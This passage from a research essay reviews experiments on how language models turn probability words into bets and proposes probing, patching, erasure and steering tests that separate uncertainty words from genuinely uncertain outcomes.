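To find each model's number for a word, Wang, Lin and colleagues offered it a choice between a stated chance of winning $100 and a bet such as "likely to win $100". They varied the stated chance from 5% to 95% in steps of 10 points. The chance at which the model picked each option half the time became its number for the word. The table shows five of the 14 words, with human values that come from Belem and colleagues:

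| Word | People | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 32B | GPT-5-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| almost certain | 95% | 88% | 98% | 98% |
| likely | 80% | 42% | 65% | 50% |
| possible | 60% | 36% | 55% | 4% |
| uncertain | 50% | 35% | 3% | 4% |
| unlikely | 25% | 33% | 3% | 3% |

The lowest chance on offer was 5%, so a figure below that means only that the model usually chose a 5% chance over the word. GPT-5-Mini apparently chose a 5% chance of $100 over a "possible" $100. It seems unlikely to interpret "possible" as 4%, since the models that Petridis and colleagues asked directly put the word at about 51%.

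A tendency to avoid vague odds could explain the difference. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) let models bet on either an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls or an urn with 50 balls in an unknown mixture. Most models almost always chose the known urn. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites research in which people took "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. An agent that judges a vague bet by the worst probability in this range would swap a "possible" win for any stated chance above 17%, even if its best guess was 42%. The switching point therefore depends on both how the model interprets the word and how strongly it avoids vague odds, much as a certainty equivalent depends on both spread and risk attitude.

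Llama 3.1 8B barely distinguished one uncertainty word from another in these bets, even though it is the model in which an uncertainty direction changed both labels and investments. Eleven of its 14 words have switching points between 31% and 44%, and the switching point for "likely" is only 9 percentage points above the one for "highly unlikely". The answer format may partly explain this. The stated chance was always option K, so a preference for one of the letters would shift every switching point.

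All these bets pay $100, so a model only has to compare the chances of winning. Even a perfect translation of the words into probabilities would not show that the model represents the spread of outcomes.

### Words in the questionnaire

For the five open models, Wang, Lin and colleagues then replaced the probabilities in the questionnaire with words. They did this in the safe lottery, the risky lottery or both. Because the two probabilities in a lottery must add up to 100%, they rescaled each pair of words:

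$$p_1'=\frac{p_1}{p_1+p_2},\qquad p_2'=\frac{p_2}{p_1+p_2}$$

For Llama, "likely" (42%) replaced 30%, and "almost certain" (88%) replaced 70%. Rescaling the two values to sum to 100% gives 32% and 68%, close to the original probabilities. But a lottery in which a $40 win is "likely" and a $10 win is "almost certain" makes little sense, since only one of them can happen.

Other words don't closely match the probabilities they replace, even after rescaling. Llama's words for 10% and 90% rescale to 26% and 74%. With those probabilities, the risky lottery above would have an expected value of about $43 instead of $19.50. Wang, Lin and colleagues use the rescaled probabilities when they refit the parameters, which accounts for the mismatch, but the model is no longer choosing between the same lotteries.

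Qwen 14B's words are much closer to the original probabilities, corresponding to 32% and 68% for one lottery and 11% and 89% for the other. With words in both lotteries, its *a* rose from 0.50 to 0.59 and its *γ* from 0.90 to 1.74. These changes reduce the weight given to a 10% chance from 0.12 to about 0.02. For the pair of lotteries above, the fitted formula implies that Qwen takes the safe one 67% of the time with numbers and roughly 85% with words.

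The apparent effect of wording is large, but the prediction for numbers comes from a fit whose average error on Qwen's actual choices is larger, at 26 points. How often a model's choice changed would be more direct evidence, but the paper reports shifts in parameters instead.

With words in both lotteries, the average error rose from 16 to 26 points for Qwen 32B but fell from 33 to 16 for Llama, so words did not always make the models more erratic. Changes in *λ* are especially hard to interpret, because all the questions with losses use 50% chances and the list of replacements has no words for 50%.

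Wang, Lin and colleagues conclude that a language model may choose differently when a word replaces a number, even if both express the same probability. They may well be right, but their experiment can't separate an effect of wording from the effects of imperfect matches between words and numbers and a dislike of vague odds. They also did not test people, who might react to the words in the same way.

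### The same belief, a different choice

Even when all the odds are in numbers, a model's choices can change while the probability it states stays the same. Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, had eight GPT models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, choose repeatedly between a bond that always pays $3 and a stock that pays either $10 or −$10. A good stock pays $10 three times out of four, and a bad one only once in four. The models didn't know which kind they had, but could learn from its payoffs. After *k* payoffs of $10 in *n* rounds, the correct probability that the stock is good is

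$$p=\frac{1}{1+3^{\,n-2k}}$$

Given this probability, the stock's expected payoff in dollars is

$$10\,(0.25+0.5p)-10\,(0.75-0.5p)=10p-5$$

This is more than the bond's $3 only if *p* is above 0.8. After one $10 payoff, *p* is 0.75, so the bond is still the better choice. After two in a row, *p* is 0.9 and the stock is better.

Before each choice, Zheng showed the model a picture, such as a smiling or crying basketball player, and asked what memories it brought to mind. The instructions said that the picture had nothing to do with the investment, but the model still chose the stock more often after more pleasant pictures. With the pictures ranked by pleasantness and divided into tenths, the share of stock choices rose by 1.68 percentage points per tenth. That is about 15 points over the nine steps from the lowest tenth to the highest, rather than the 16.8 points given by multiplying by ten.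 The model's stated probability that the stock was good rose by only about 0.03 points per step and stayed close to the correct value.

Timing may explain some of this contrast. The models stated their probability after they had chosen and seen the stock's latest payoff, so the picture's influence could have faded by then. When Zheng asked for the probability straight after the picture, the picture had a small effect on it. Choices still responded to the picture much more strongly than the stated probabilities could explain. The GPT-5 models were less susceptible than the older ones.

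A pleasant picture could move the model's choice from the bond to the stock either by making it more optimistic about the stock or by lowering the probability it requires before it buys. The choices alone can't distinguish these explanations, because they show only whether the model's estimate is above its threshold. For the same reason, a model that buys at a *p* of 0.7 isn't necessarily mistaken about the odds, since the threshold of 0.8 is for a model that is indifferent to risk.

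### Inferring a belief from many choices

Varying the stakes helps to separate estimates from thresholds. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, describe a yes-or-no decision with the formula

$$\operatorname{logit}P(\text{act})=\alpha+\beta\,\bigl(\operatorname{logit}z-\operatorname{logit}\tau\bigr)$$

where *z* is the model's degree of belief, *τ* is the threshold that the stakes imply, *α* is a general tendency to act and *β* is how sharply the model responds. In a single kind of decision, a higher *α* looks just like a higher *z*. Smolin and Wilder therefore collected 16 different answers on each of 500 cases in each of three fields, which included screening patients for kidney disease. Some prompts asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet at stated odds. They inferred *z* from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest.

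For the most capable models, one number per case predicted the other answers well. When these models compared two cases, the prediction put the cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's choices in simplified medical diagnoses are consistent with the probabilities it reports, without assuming how much the model values each outcome. It also found only small discrepancies between choices and reported probabilities in the strongest models.

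These results are compatible with Zheng's. Smolin and Wilder's cases differ widely in how likely the event is, and a model can rank them correctly even if a picture shifts all its decisions by 15 points. Consistency also depends on the task. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models often state their doubt about an answer accurately but don't act on it, even when a wrong answer carries a severe penalty.

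### Word maps and gambling in people

How people think about uncertainty words is loosely related to how they gamble. In one experiment, 135 people arranged 18 words, such as "vague", "risky" and "inevitable", so that words with similar meanings were close together, then made 91 choices between gambles with stated probabilities. People with similar arrangements tended to make similar choices, with a correlation of 0.21.

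The arrangements mostly followed a single dimension, which was closely related to both the probability people associated with each word and how pleasant they found it. So people's uncertainty words also combine uncertainty with bad news. People tended to link these words to low probabilities rather than an even chance, which makes GPT-5-Mini's reluctance to bet on an "uncertain" $100 look less strange.

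A correlation across people can't establish that each person uses the same representation for words and gambles. A generally pessimistic person might both group the words differently and avoid risky bets. All the gambles had known odds, so the result may not extend to gambles with unknown odds.

### Two routes to the same choice

If a model uses a shared representation for its choices, "likely" and 70% should lead to the same decisions, provided that the model takes "likely" to mean 70% and the experiment rules out any dislike of vague odds. If the decisions still differed consistently under those conditions, that would be good evidence against a shared representation. None of the experiments above meets both conditions.

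A model that makes the same choice when a gamble's chance of winning is given as "likely" or "70%" does not necessarily represent the two in the same way. It might have learned from stories and advice columns that people accept bets with a "likely" win, and separately learned to multiply percentages by prizes. Offered a sure $50 or a gamble for $100, it would choose the gamble with either wording, even though the two methods share no internal pattern.

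Offering many different prizes would expose a crude rule of this kind, but not a model that simply converts "likely" into 70% and does the arithmetic. That model's choices would be consistent across all the bets, but it could still fail to detect that a pending court ruling makes a company's profits uncertain, because the text would contain no probability word or percentage to convert.

A model that learns one kind of bet may not even succeed at others. In *Can Language Representation Models Think in Bets?*, Tang and Kejriwal (2022) trained four small models on bet questions, and performance fell by more than 25% on average when the structure of the questions changed. Today's models are far more capable, but a researcher would still have to test them on uncertain situations as well as on words and percentages. Asking for a forecast range instead of a choice would keep risk attitude out of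 the answer, but a model could still produce the same range by two separate routes.

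## A test that separates uncertainty words from uncertain situations

Texts about uncertain outcomes usually contain words such as "unclear", so a useful test needs texts that describe uncertain outcomes without those words and texts that use those words about certain outcomes. The experiment below is a proposal, not a published study. It varies the wording and the uncertainty of the outcome separately while keeping the expected value fixed, then checks whether the model uses the information that a probe can read from its activations.

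Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B are good starting points because so many earlier experiments used them. Researchers should prompt each model to estimate how far revenue could vary in each text before examining its internals. If a model can't do this, a failure on the internal tests would mean little.

### Four texts with the same mean

Each story has four versions:

| | Outcome open | Outcome settled |
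|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty word | After a year of negotiation, a coin toss on Friday will decide the firm's revenue for next year. Heads brings in $10 million and tails brings in $2 million. | After a year of negotiation, a contract signed on Friday covers the firm's sales for next year. It brings in $6 million. |
| Uncertainty word | After a year of uncertainty, a coin toss on Friday will decide the firm's revenue for next year. Heads brings in $10 million and tails brings in $2 million. | After a year of uncertainty, a contract signed on Friday covers the firm's sales for next year. It brings in $6 million. |

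The coin toss and the contract both give an expected revenue of $6 million, but the standard deviation is $4 million for the coin toss and zero for the contract. The opening phrase is about the past year, so changing "negotiation" to "uncertainty" does not make next year's revenue any more uncertain.

To check for false alarms, the test includes passages that contain the word "uncertainty" but describe settled situations. *False Sense of Security* (2025) ran a similar check in safety research. It tested probes meant to detect malicious requests on harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process, and the probes flagged 40% to 80% of them.

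"Uncertainty" is also a more negative word than "negotiation", so the test includes a third opening, "After a year of losses", to measure how much of any response to "uncertainty" is a response to bad news.

Only the open texts in the table mention a coin, so they still differ from the settled ones in more than spread. A stricter version changes only the numbers. The open text is, "The firm tosses a coin on Friday. Heads brings in $10 million and tails brings in $2 million." In the settled texts, heads and tails both bring in $10 million, or both bring in $2 million.

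A classifier that adds up a score for each word can't rank these open texts above the settled ones. If "10" scores *a* and "2" scores *b*, every open text scores *a* + *b*, while the settled texts score 2*a* or 2*b*, one higher than *a* + *b* and the other lower, so the classifier's AUROC is exactly 50%. Accuracy is a worse measure because a well-placed cut-off could still classify 75% of the texts correctly.

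A model might pass this version just by detecting that two numbers differ. To control for that, another settled text also has two different numbers: "The firm has signed two contracts. One brings in $5 million and the other brings in $1 million."

### Three effects from four numbers

Suppose that researchers have a candidate direction for uncertainty. They run the four texts through the model without asking it anything, so that it has no answer to prepare, and record each text's position along the direction at the final full stop. Let *y* be that position. Its first index is 1 if the uncertainty word is present and its second is 1 if the outcome is open. Then

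$$\text{word effect}=\frac{(y_{11}-y_{01})+(y_{10}-y_{00})}{2}$$

$$\text{situation effect}=\frac{(y_{11}-y_{10})+(y_{01}-y_{00})}{2}$$

$$\text{interaction}=(y_{11}-y_{01})-(y_{10}-y_{00})$$

The interaction is the extra effect that the word has when the outcome is open. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| Invented example | Settled, no word | Settled, word | Open, no word | Open, word | Word effect | Situation effect | Interaction |
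|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.2 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Direction A mostly follows the situation and direction B follows the word. Direction C scores the coin toss higher than the contract only when the word is present. Its word and situation effects are equally large, so without checking the interaction, one could mistake it for a shared representation. The comparison between the two texts in the top row of the first table matters most for determining whether a model represents uncertainty without the words for it.

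Researchers should calculate the three effects for each story and then average over stories. Four versions of one story are not four independent observations.

Researchers should also decide in advance to measure at the full stop, rather than search for the token with the highest score. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) examined where directions for emotions peaked in ordinary text. About half of the peaks (51.5%) fell on tokens with no conceptual content, compared with 66% for 200 random directions. Although the emotion directions did better than chance, the location of a peak is a poor guide to where a model represents something.

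### Betting, insurance and court rulings

One kind of story isn't enough, because a direction could be specific to business news.

In the betting version, Maria and her brother toss a coin, and she gets $100 for heads and nothing for tails. In the settled version, he gives her $50.

In the insurance version, the settled text describes a danger. Tom farms in a valley where hail hits half of the farms every summer. His harvest sells for $10,000 without hail and $2,000 with it, so he expects $6,000, with a standard deviation of $4,000. In the settled text, his insurer pays him $8,000 after hail and charges $4,000 either way, so he ends up with $6,000 whether or not it hails. This text contains more words about hail and insurance than the open one, but the outcome has no spread. The model has to do some arithmetic to work that out.

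In the court version, a judge will award the firm either $10 million or $2 million on Monday, while in the settled version the two sides have agreed on $6 million. Without odds, the expected award could be anything between $2 million and $10 million, so the mean isn't held fixed. A variant of the court version adds that the court chose the higher sum in 50 of the last 100 similar cases. Comparing the court versions with and without these odds shows whether a direction responds to risk, to ambiguity or to both.

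A recipe in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) can generate many more numbers. It fixes the expected value *μ* and the probability *p* of the larger payoff, draws the smaller payoff at random and solves for the larger one:

$$x_{\text{high}}=\frac{\mu-(1-p)\,x_{\text{low}}}{p}$$

If *μ* is $6 million, *p* is one half and the smaller payoff is $2 million, the larger payoff is $10 million. For the same *μ*, if *p* is one quarter and the smaller payoff is $4 million, the larger payoff is $12 million.

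Researchers should then test the probes on a kind of story that was not in the training data. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) shows how much this can matter. Linear probes on Llama 2 7B predicted the coordinates of new places well when the training set included places from the same continents. When Barenholtz held out a whole continent, the predictions were worse than always guessing the average location of that continent's places.

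### A bet with changing odds

The four texts compare some uncertainty with none. A graded test measures whether the model's activation along a direction changes with the amount of uncertainty, and it more clearly separates the spread of possible outcomes from danger.

The text reads: "A bag holds 10 balls, 3 of them red. Maria draws one and gets $100 if it is red." Only the number of red balls changes, and no word like "likely" appears, so nobody has to work out which probability the model attaches to such a word. If *p* is the share of red balls, the standard deviation in dollars is

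$$\sigma=100\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

| Red balls | Expected win | Standard deviation | Chance of winning nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $0 | 100% |
| 1 | $10 | $30 | 90% |
| 3 | $30 | $45.83 | 70% |
| 5 | $50 | $50 | 50% |
| 7 | $70 | $45.83 | 30% |
| 9 | $90 | $30 | 10% |
| 10 | $100 | $0 | 0% |

Values along a direction for spread should form a hump that peaks at five red balls. As the number of red balls goes from zero to ten, values along a direction for danger should fall steadily, and values along a direction for good prospects should rise steadily. Because the hump is symmetrical, it is uncorrelated with the straight lines, so a regression can measure the hump and the linear trend separately.

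Neuroscientists have used the same contrast to find separate signals in the brain. *Explicit neural signals reflecting reward uncertainty* (Schultz, Preuschoff and colleagues, 2008) reviews an experiment in which monkeys saw pictures that predicted a drop of juice with a probability of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. Most of the dopamine neurons responded to a picture with a brief burst that grew with the probability of juice. At least a third also showed a slower response, which was strongest at 50%. When two different amounts of juice were equally likely, the slower response grew with the difference between them.

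In *Neurons in the primate dorsal striatum signal the uncertainty of object–reward associations*, monkeys saw objects that predicted uncertain rewards and, as a control, objects that predicted smaller, certain rewards with the same expected values. The researchers selected 20 neurons that responded to uncertain objects. These neurons responded most when the chance of reward was 50%, and the example neuron did not respond to the certain rewards. The equivalent control for Maria is a text in which she draws a ball and gets $30 whatever its colour. Activity along a direction for expected value would vary with expected value in the same way in both sets of texts, while activity along a direction for spread would stay flat across the certain ones.

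Three more changes rule out other explanations of a hump or a slope:

- In a bag of 20 balls, five red balls mean a probability of 25%. If the peak stays at five, the direction is responding to the number 5.
- Doubling the prize doubles the standard deviation but leaves the entropy of the draw unchanged. A direction for entropy would show the same hump at both prizes.
- Adding a guaranteed $1,000 leaves the standard deviation unchanged but makes it tiny relative to the total. This matters because the standard deviation divided by the expected win falls steadily as *p* rises, so a direction for relative spread could look like one for danger.

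Sofroniew and colleagues varied a Tylenol dose in much the same way. Barenholtz thinks such graded scenarios and steering are the most likely sources of evidence about the model itself, because averaged word associations can't reproduce their results.

### Training on words and testing on situations

The direction can be derived from either kind of text. The word set consists of assertions without supporting facts, such as "The firm's forecast of $6 million for next year is uncertain" and the same sentence with "certain" instead. Other pairs use phrases like "up in the air" and "set in stone". The situation set consists of the open and settled texts that contain no uncertainty words.

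Researchers train a probe on the word set and test it on the situation set, then do the reverse. They should also test each probe on new texts of the kind it was trained on. If a situation probe fails on new situations, researchers can't tell from its failure on words whether words and situations share a representation.

The threshold needs care, as Wang and colleagues found when their templated direction labelled most of the low-uncertainty earnings statements as high. A few texts of the target kind can supply a new one,

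$$b=\frac{d\cdot(\mu_{\text{open}}+\mu_{\text{settled}})}{2}$$

where *d* is the original direction and each *μ* is the average vector of one group of target texts. The probe calls a text open if its position along *d* exceeds *b*. Only *b* changes, whereas the mass-mean probe also tilted the direction. AUROC, which needs no threshold, makes a good second measure.

Researchers should also report the angle between the word and situation directions, calculated from average differences as well as regression weights. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B play three betting games and trained readouts to distinguish games that ended in bankruptcy from games the model left voluntarily. The weights for different games were nearly at right angles, so comparing only the weights would have missed a small component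 that the average differences shared.

### What a probe can score without the model

A text without uncertainty words can still reveal uncertainty through related words, just as a story can mention a funeral without naming grief. Barenholtz tested static word vectors, which assign each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it, and averaged them over stories whose writer had to avoid naming the character's emotion. No language model processed the stories, but the averages still distinguished each of twelve emotions from the others with an AUROC of 84% to 88%.

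A classifier could use words such as "coin", "judge" and "hailstorm" to identify uncertain situations. The baselines should therefore include averaged word vectors and a bag-of-words classifier, which counts words but ignores their order. Both should use the same training and test texts as the probe. In *Structured but Silent*, where the test requests had misleading surface words, probes on Llama 3.1 8B identified the targeted capability 79% of the time. A classifier that counted short word sequences and one that used sentence embeddings each did so about 62% of the time.

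Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turns such comparisons into a scale. The floor is what simple inputs already predict, and the ceiling is what the whole input could predict. The useful figure is the share of the gap that the probe covers:

$$U=\frac{\text{probe}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}$$

In one of Garg's experiments, a probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 when the data changed because the new data contained less information, not because the representation was worse. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe covered 78% of the gap between floor and ceiling before the change and 82% after it.

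When Garg applied a text-only floor to four well-known claims about what language models represent, some held up, but the text alone largely explained others. For the coin toss and the contract, the ceiling is a perfect score because the facts determine the answer. If, hypothetically, a word count scored 70% and the probe scored 85%, the probe would have covered half of the gap between the word count and a perfect score.

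A probe may also memorise its training texts. Each Llama vector has 4,096 numbers, so a linear probe trained on 400 texts can nearly always fit any set of labels, including random ones. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced control tasks, which give each word a random label that stays the same in every sentence. They defined selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control. On parts of speech, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26 points. A small neural network scored about the same on the real task, 97.3%, but it scored 92.8% on the control, so it could have memorised nearly everything.

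The proposed experiment can assign each story one random label, shared by all its versions. A probe that recovers those labels from new versions has learned to recognise individual stories.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such a task is unlike natural language, and that the best model for it is a pure memoriser. A second control partly answers this objection. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffled the real labels among states at the same position in a model's reasoning, so that position alone couldn't explain a probe's success. Shuffling the labels "open" and "settled" within each kind of story would similarly show whether a probe only distinguishes court cases from coin tosses.

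### Moving vectors between the two kinds of text

Transfer shows that researchers can use one direction to detect uncertainty in both kinds of text. To test whether the model also uses that direction for both, they can patch activations along it from one kind of text into the other.

They save the vector at the full stop of "The firm's forecast of $6 million for next year is uncertain" and insert it at the full stop of the contract text. They then prompt the model for a range of likely revenue. If the model uses a shared representation, the range should widen. As a control, they insert a vector from the sentence with "certain" instead. In the reverse test, they take the vector from the coin toss and insert it into the sentence with "certain".

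A whole vector also carries tone and topic, so a narrower patch should accompany it. With *d* at length one,

$$h_{\text{target}}\leftarrow h_{\text{target}}+\left[d\cdot(h_{\text{source}}-h_{\text{target}})\right]d$$

changes only the target's position along *d* and can't push it further than a real text does.

A failed patch at a single layer wouldn't prove much. In translation and tense tasks, Shih and colleagues replaced the final vector with one from a prompt that produces the right answer. Replacing it at one layer had 1.4% of the effect of replacing it at that layer and every later one in Qwen, and −1.5% in Llama. Researchers should therefore try both single layers and longer runs of layers. They should patch only at the full stop, before the question appears, so that the patch can't simply copy an answer.

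Another experiment by Shih and colleagues suggests a stricter test. They trained models to track a changing state in writing, then edited the internal vector for one written state without changing the text. The models usually applied the next move to the edited state (80% and 91% of the time in two versions of the task), compared with about 2% after random edits of the same kind. The edit changed the value the models were working with, not just their answer.

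The equivalent here is to patch spread into the contract text and continue the story with "An investor buys half of this revenue for $3 million." If the revenue were $10 million or $2 million, the firm would end up with $8 million or $4 million after the sale. The expected value stays at $6 million and the standard deviation halves to $2 million. The model's range should therefore narrow by about half if the patch has given it a spread to work with, but there is no reason to expect this if the patch only makes it output "a wide range".

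### Erasing the word direction

Erasure asks the opposite question. If researchers remove what separates "uncertain" from "certain", can a probe still tell a coin toss from a contract?

*LEACE* (2023) gives a method with a proof behind it. No linear classifier can beat a constant guess, on any of the usual convex measures of error, if and only if all the groups have the same average vector. LEACE makes the averages equal with the smallest possible change:

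$$r(h)=h-W^{+}PW(h-\mu)$$

Here *μ* is the average of all the vectors. *W* rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction, *P* keeps only the part that correlates with the label, and *W*⁺ undoes the rescaling. With two labels, this removes at most one direction.

Researchers fit the eraser on the word set, apply it to the situation texts and train a new probe on the result. They repeat this with erasers for unrelated concepts, such as past and future tense, to see how much damage erasing any concept does.

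A probe could survive the erasure even if words and situations overlap heavily. Suppose that after rescaling, the open and settled texts form two bell-shaped clouds whose centres are a distance *D* apart, and let *c* be the cosine between the word and situation directions. Erasing the word direction leaves

$$D'=D\sqrt{1-c^2},\qquad \text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{D'}{\sqrt 2}\right)$$

where *Φ* is the cumulative normal distribution. With *D* at 4 and a cosine of 0.8, the distance falls to 2.4, but the AUROC only falls from 99.8% to 95.5%. A reader who saw the 95.5% alone would wrongly conclude that words and situations have little in common. Researchers should report the loss of distance as well.

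The guarantee is also incomplete. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that groups with equal averages can still rank differently. If every uncertain sentence scores 0 and the certain ones score −1, −1, −1 and 3, both groups average 0, yet an uncertain sentence outranks a certain one three times out of four. So the first check after an erasure is whether the word set itself has become unreadable.

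If we erase the information at only one layer, later layers can also rebuild it from other tokens. *LEACE* describes a procedure that erases a concept at every layer. If the model still gives a wide range for the coin toss after this procedure, it doesn't need the linear direction for uncertainty words to represent the gamble.

### Steering against directions of equal size

Steering strength should be measured in units of the natural difference between open and settled texts, and tested at half, one and two units in both directions. Testing several strengths is necessary because it is hard to guess which will be useful. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, labelled 1.4 million steered answers across 150 concepts and found that the range of strengths that worked varied greatly between concepts.

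If the model answers with a label, half of the prompts should swap the labels' meanings, so that a push towards the word "HIGH" can't be mistaken for a push towards uncertainty.

Every result also needs to be compared with the effects of other directions of the same length. Shih and colleagues steered Qwen 2.5 7B to change verbs from present to past tense, and their vector produced 54% of the reference effect. A vector for a different task, rescaled to the same length, produced 67%, and a random direction produced 18%. Comparing the tense vector with random directions alone would have hidden the fact that an unrelated vector worked about as well. The effect was much more selective in Llama 3.1 8B, where none of the alternatives produced more than 9%.

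The comparison set for uncertainty should therefore include directions for bad news, danger and caution. It should also include a control that Yang, Jiang and colleagues use in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026). They shuffle the training examples between the two groups and average the differences as usual. This gives a direction made from the same texts but without the concept. Researchers would have to rescale this direction because the shuffled differences largely cancel.

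### A forecast range and an investment

After each patch, erasure or push, the model gives a forecast of the firm's revenue, a range that should contain the actual revenue with 80% probability, and the amount it would invest in the firm out of $1,000.

For the coin toss, the correct range runs from $2 million to $10 million, because any range that leaves out one outcome covers only 50% of the probability. For the contract, the correct range has zero width. These answers don't depend on risk attitude, whereas the investment does.

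Together, the answers help identify what an intervention changed. A larger perceived spread should widen the range, leave the expected revenue at $6 million, and reduce the investment if the model dislikes risk. Bad news should lower the expected revenue. Caution alone should reduce the investment without changing either forecast. But a cautious model might also widen its range to avoid being wrong, so the comparison with the caution direction is especially important for this question.

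A two-outcome gamble is too crude to show a gradual change in the range. In a better text, the firm will draw one of eleven sealed envelopes, which contain $1 million, $2 million and so on up to $11 million. The range covering the middle nine amounts runs from $2 million to $10 million, a width of $8 million. If the amounts instead rise from $5 million to $7 million in steps of $200,000, the mean is still $6 million but the width falls to $1.6 million.

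The experiment should include these questions even if the probes do very well, because a probe can read information that the model doesn't use. Lee and colleagues found that in both Gemma and Llama, the models the experiment would start with, a direction built from the model's own betting changed how much it wagered, while the features that best indicated the risk did not.

### What each answer predicts

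In this table, "word direction" means the direction from the word set, and "floor" means the best text-only baseline.

| Test | Shared representation | Word-bound representation | Separate representations | Danger or bad news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four texts, word direction | Coin toss scores above contract even without the word | Only the word raises the score | Only the word raises the score | "Losses" raises the score about as much as "uncertainty" |
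| Bag of balls, word direction | Hump with its peak at a probability of 50% | Flat | Flat | Falls steadily as red balls replace others |
| Word probe tested on situations | Well above the floor | At the floor | At the floor | Above the floor mainly where an outcome is bad |
| Situation probe tested on new situations | Well above the floor | At the floor | Well above the floor | Above the floor mainly where an outcome is bad |
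| Situation probe tested on words | Well above the floor | At the floor | At the floor | Above the floor for gloomy words |
| Erasing the word direction | Situations become much harder to read | Nothing to lose | Little change | Bad outcomes become harder to read |
| Patching or steering the contract text with the word direction | Range widens, expected revenue stays the same | More hedging, same range | More hedging, same range | Expected revenue falls |

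Real results will probably not fill a single column, and some mixtures would stay ambiguous.

The word direction might work on coin tosses but not on court rulings. That could mean the model represents risk and ambiguity separately, or just that rulings are harder to understand. If adding the court's past record restores the effect, the direction probably failed because the odds were missing. If it doesn't, either explanation could still be right.

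Transfer might also work in only one direction, so that a probe trained on situations works on words but a probe trained on words fails on situations. In that case, the model may have a shared pattern that the word set captures badly, perhaps because "uncertain" and "certain" differ in many other ways. A larger and more varied word set could settle this, but there is no obvious point to stop enlarging it.

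Probes might transfer well even if steering and patching change nothing. In that case, the model may not use the direction, or a second copy of the information may keep the answer stable. Erasure at every layer would help distinguish these explanations only if it changed the range.

The hardest case to interpret is a model that gives correct ranges for every text even though no probe can read the spread at the full stop. The model may compute the spread only when a question requires it, or store it in a form that a linear probe can't read. Repeating the measurements with the question placed before the text would test the first explanation, but the probe might then be reading the answer the model is about to give.
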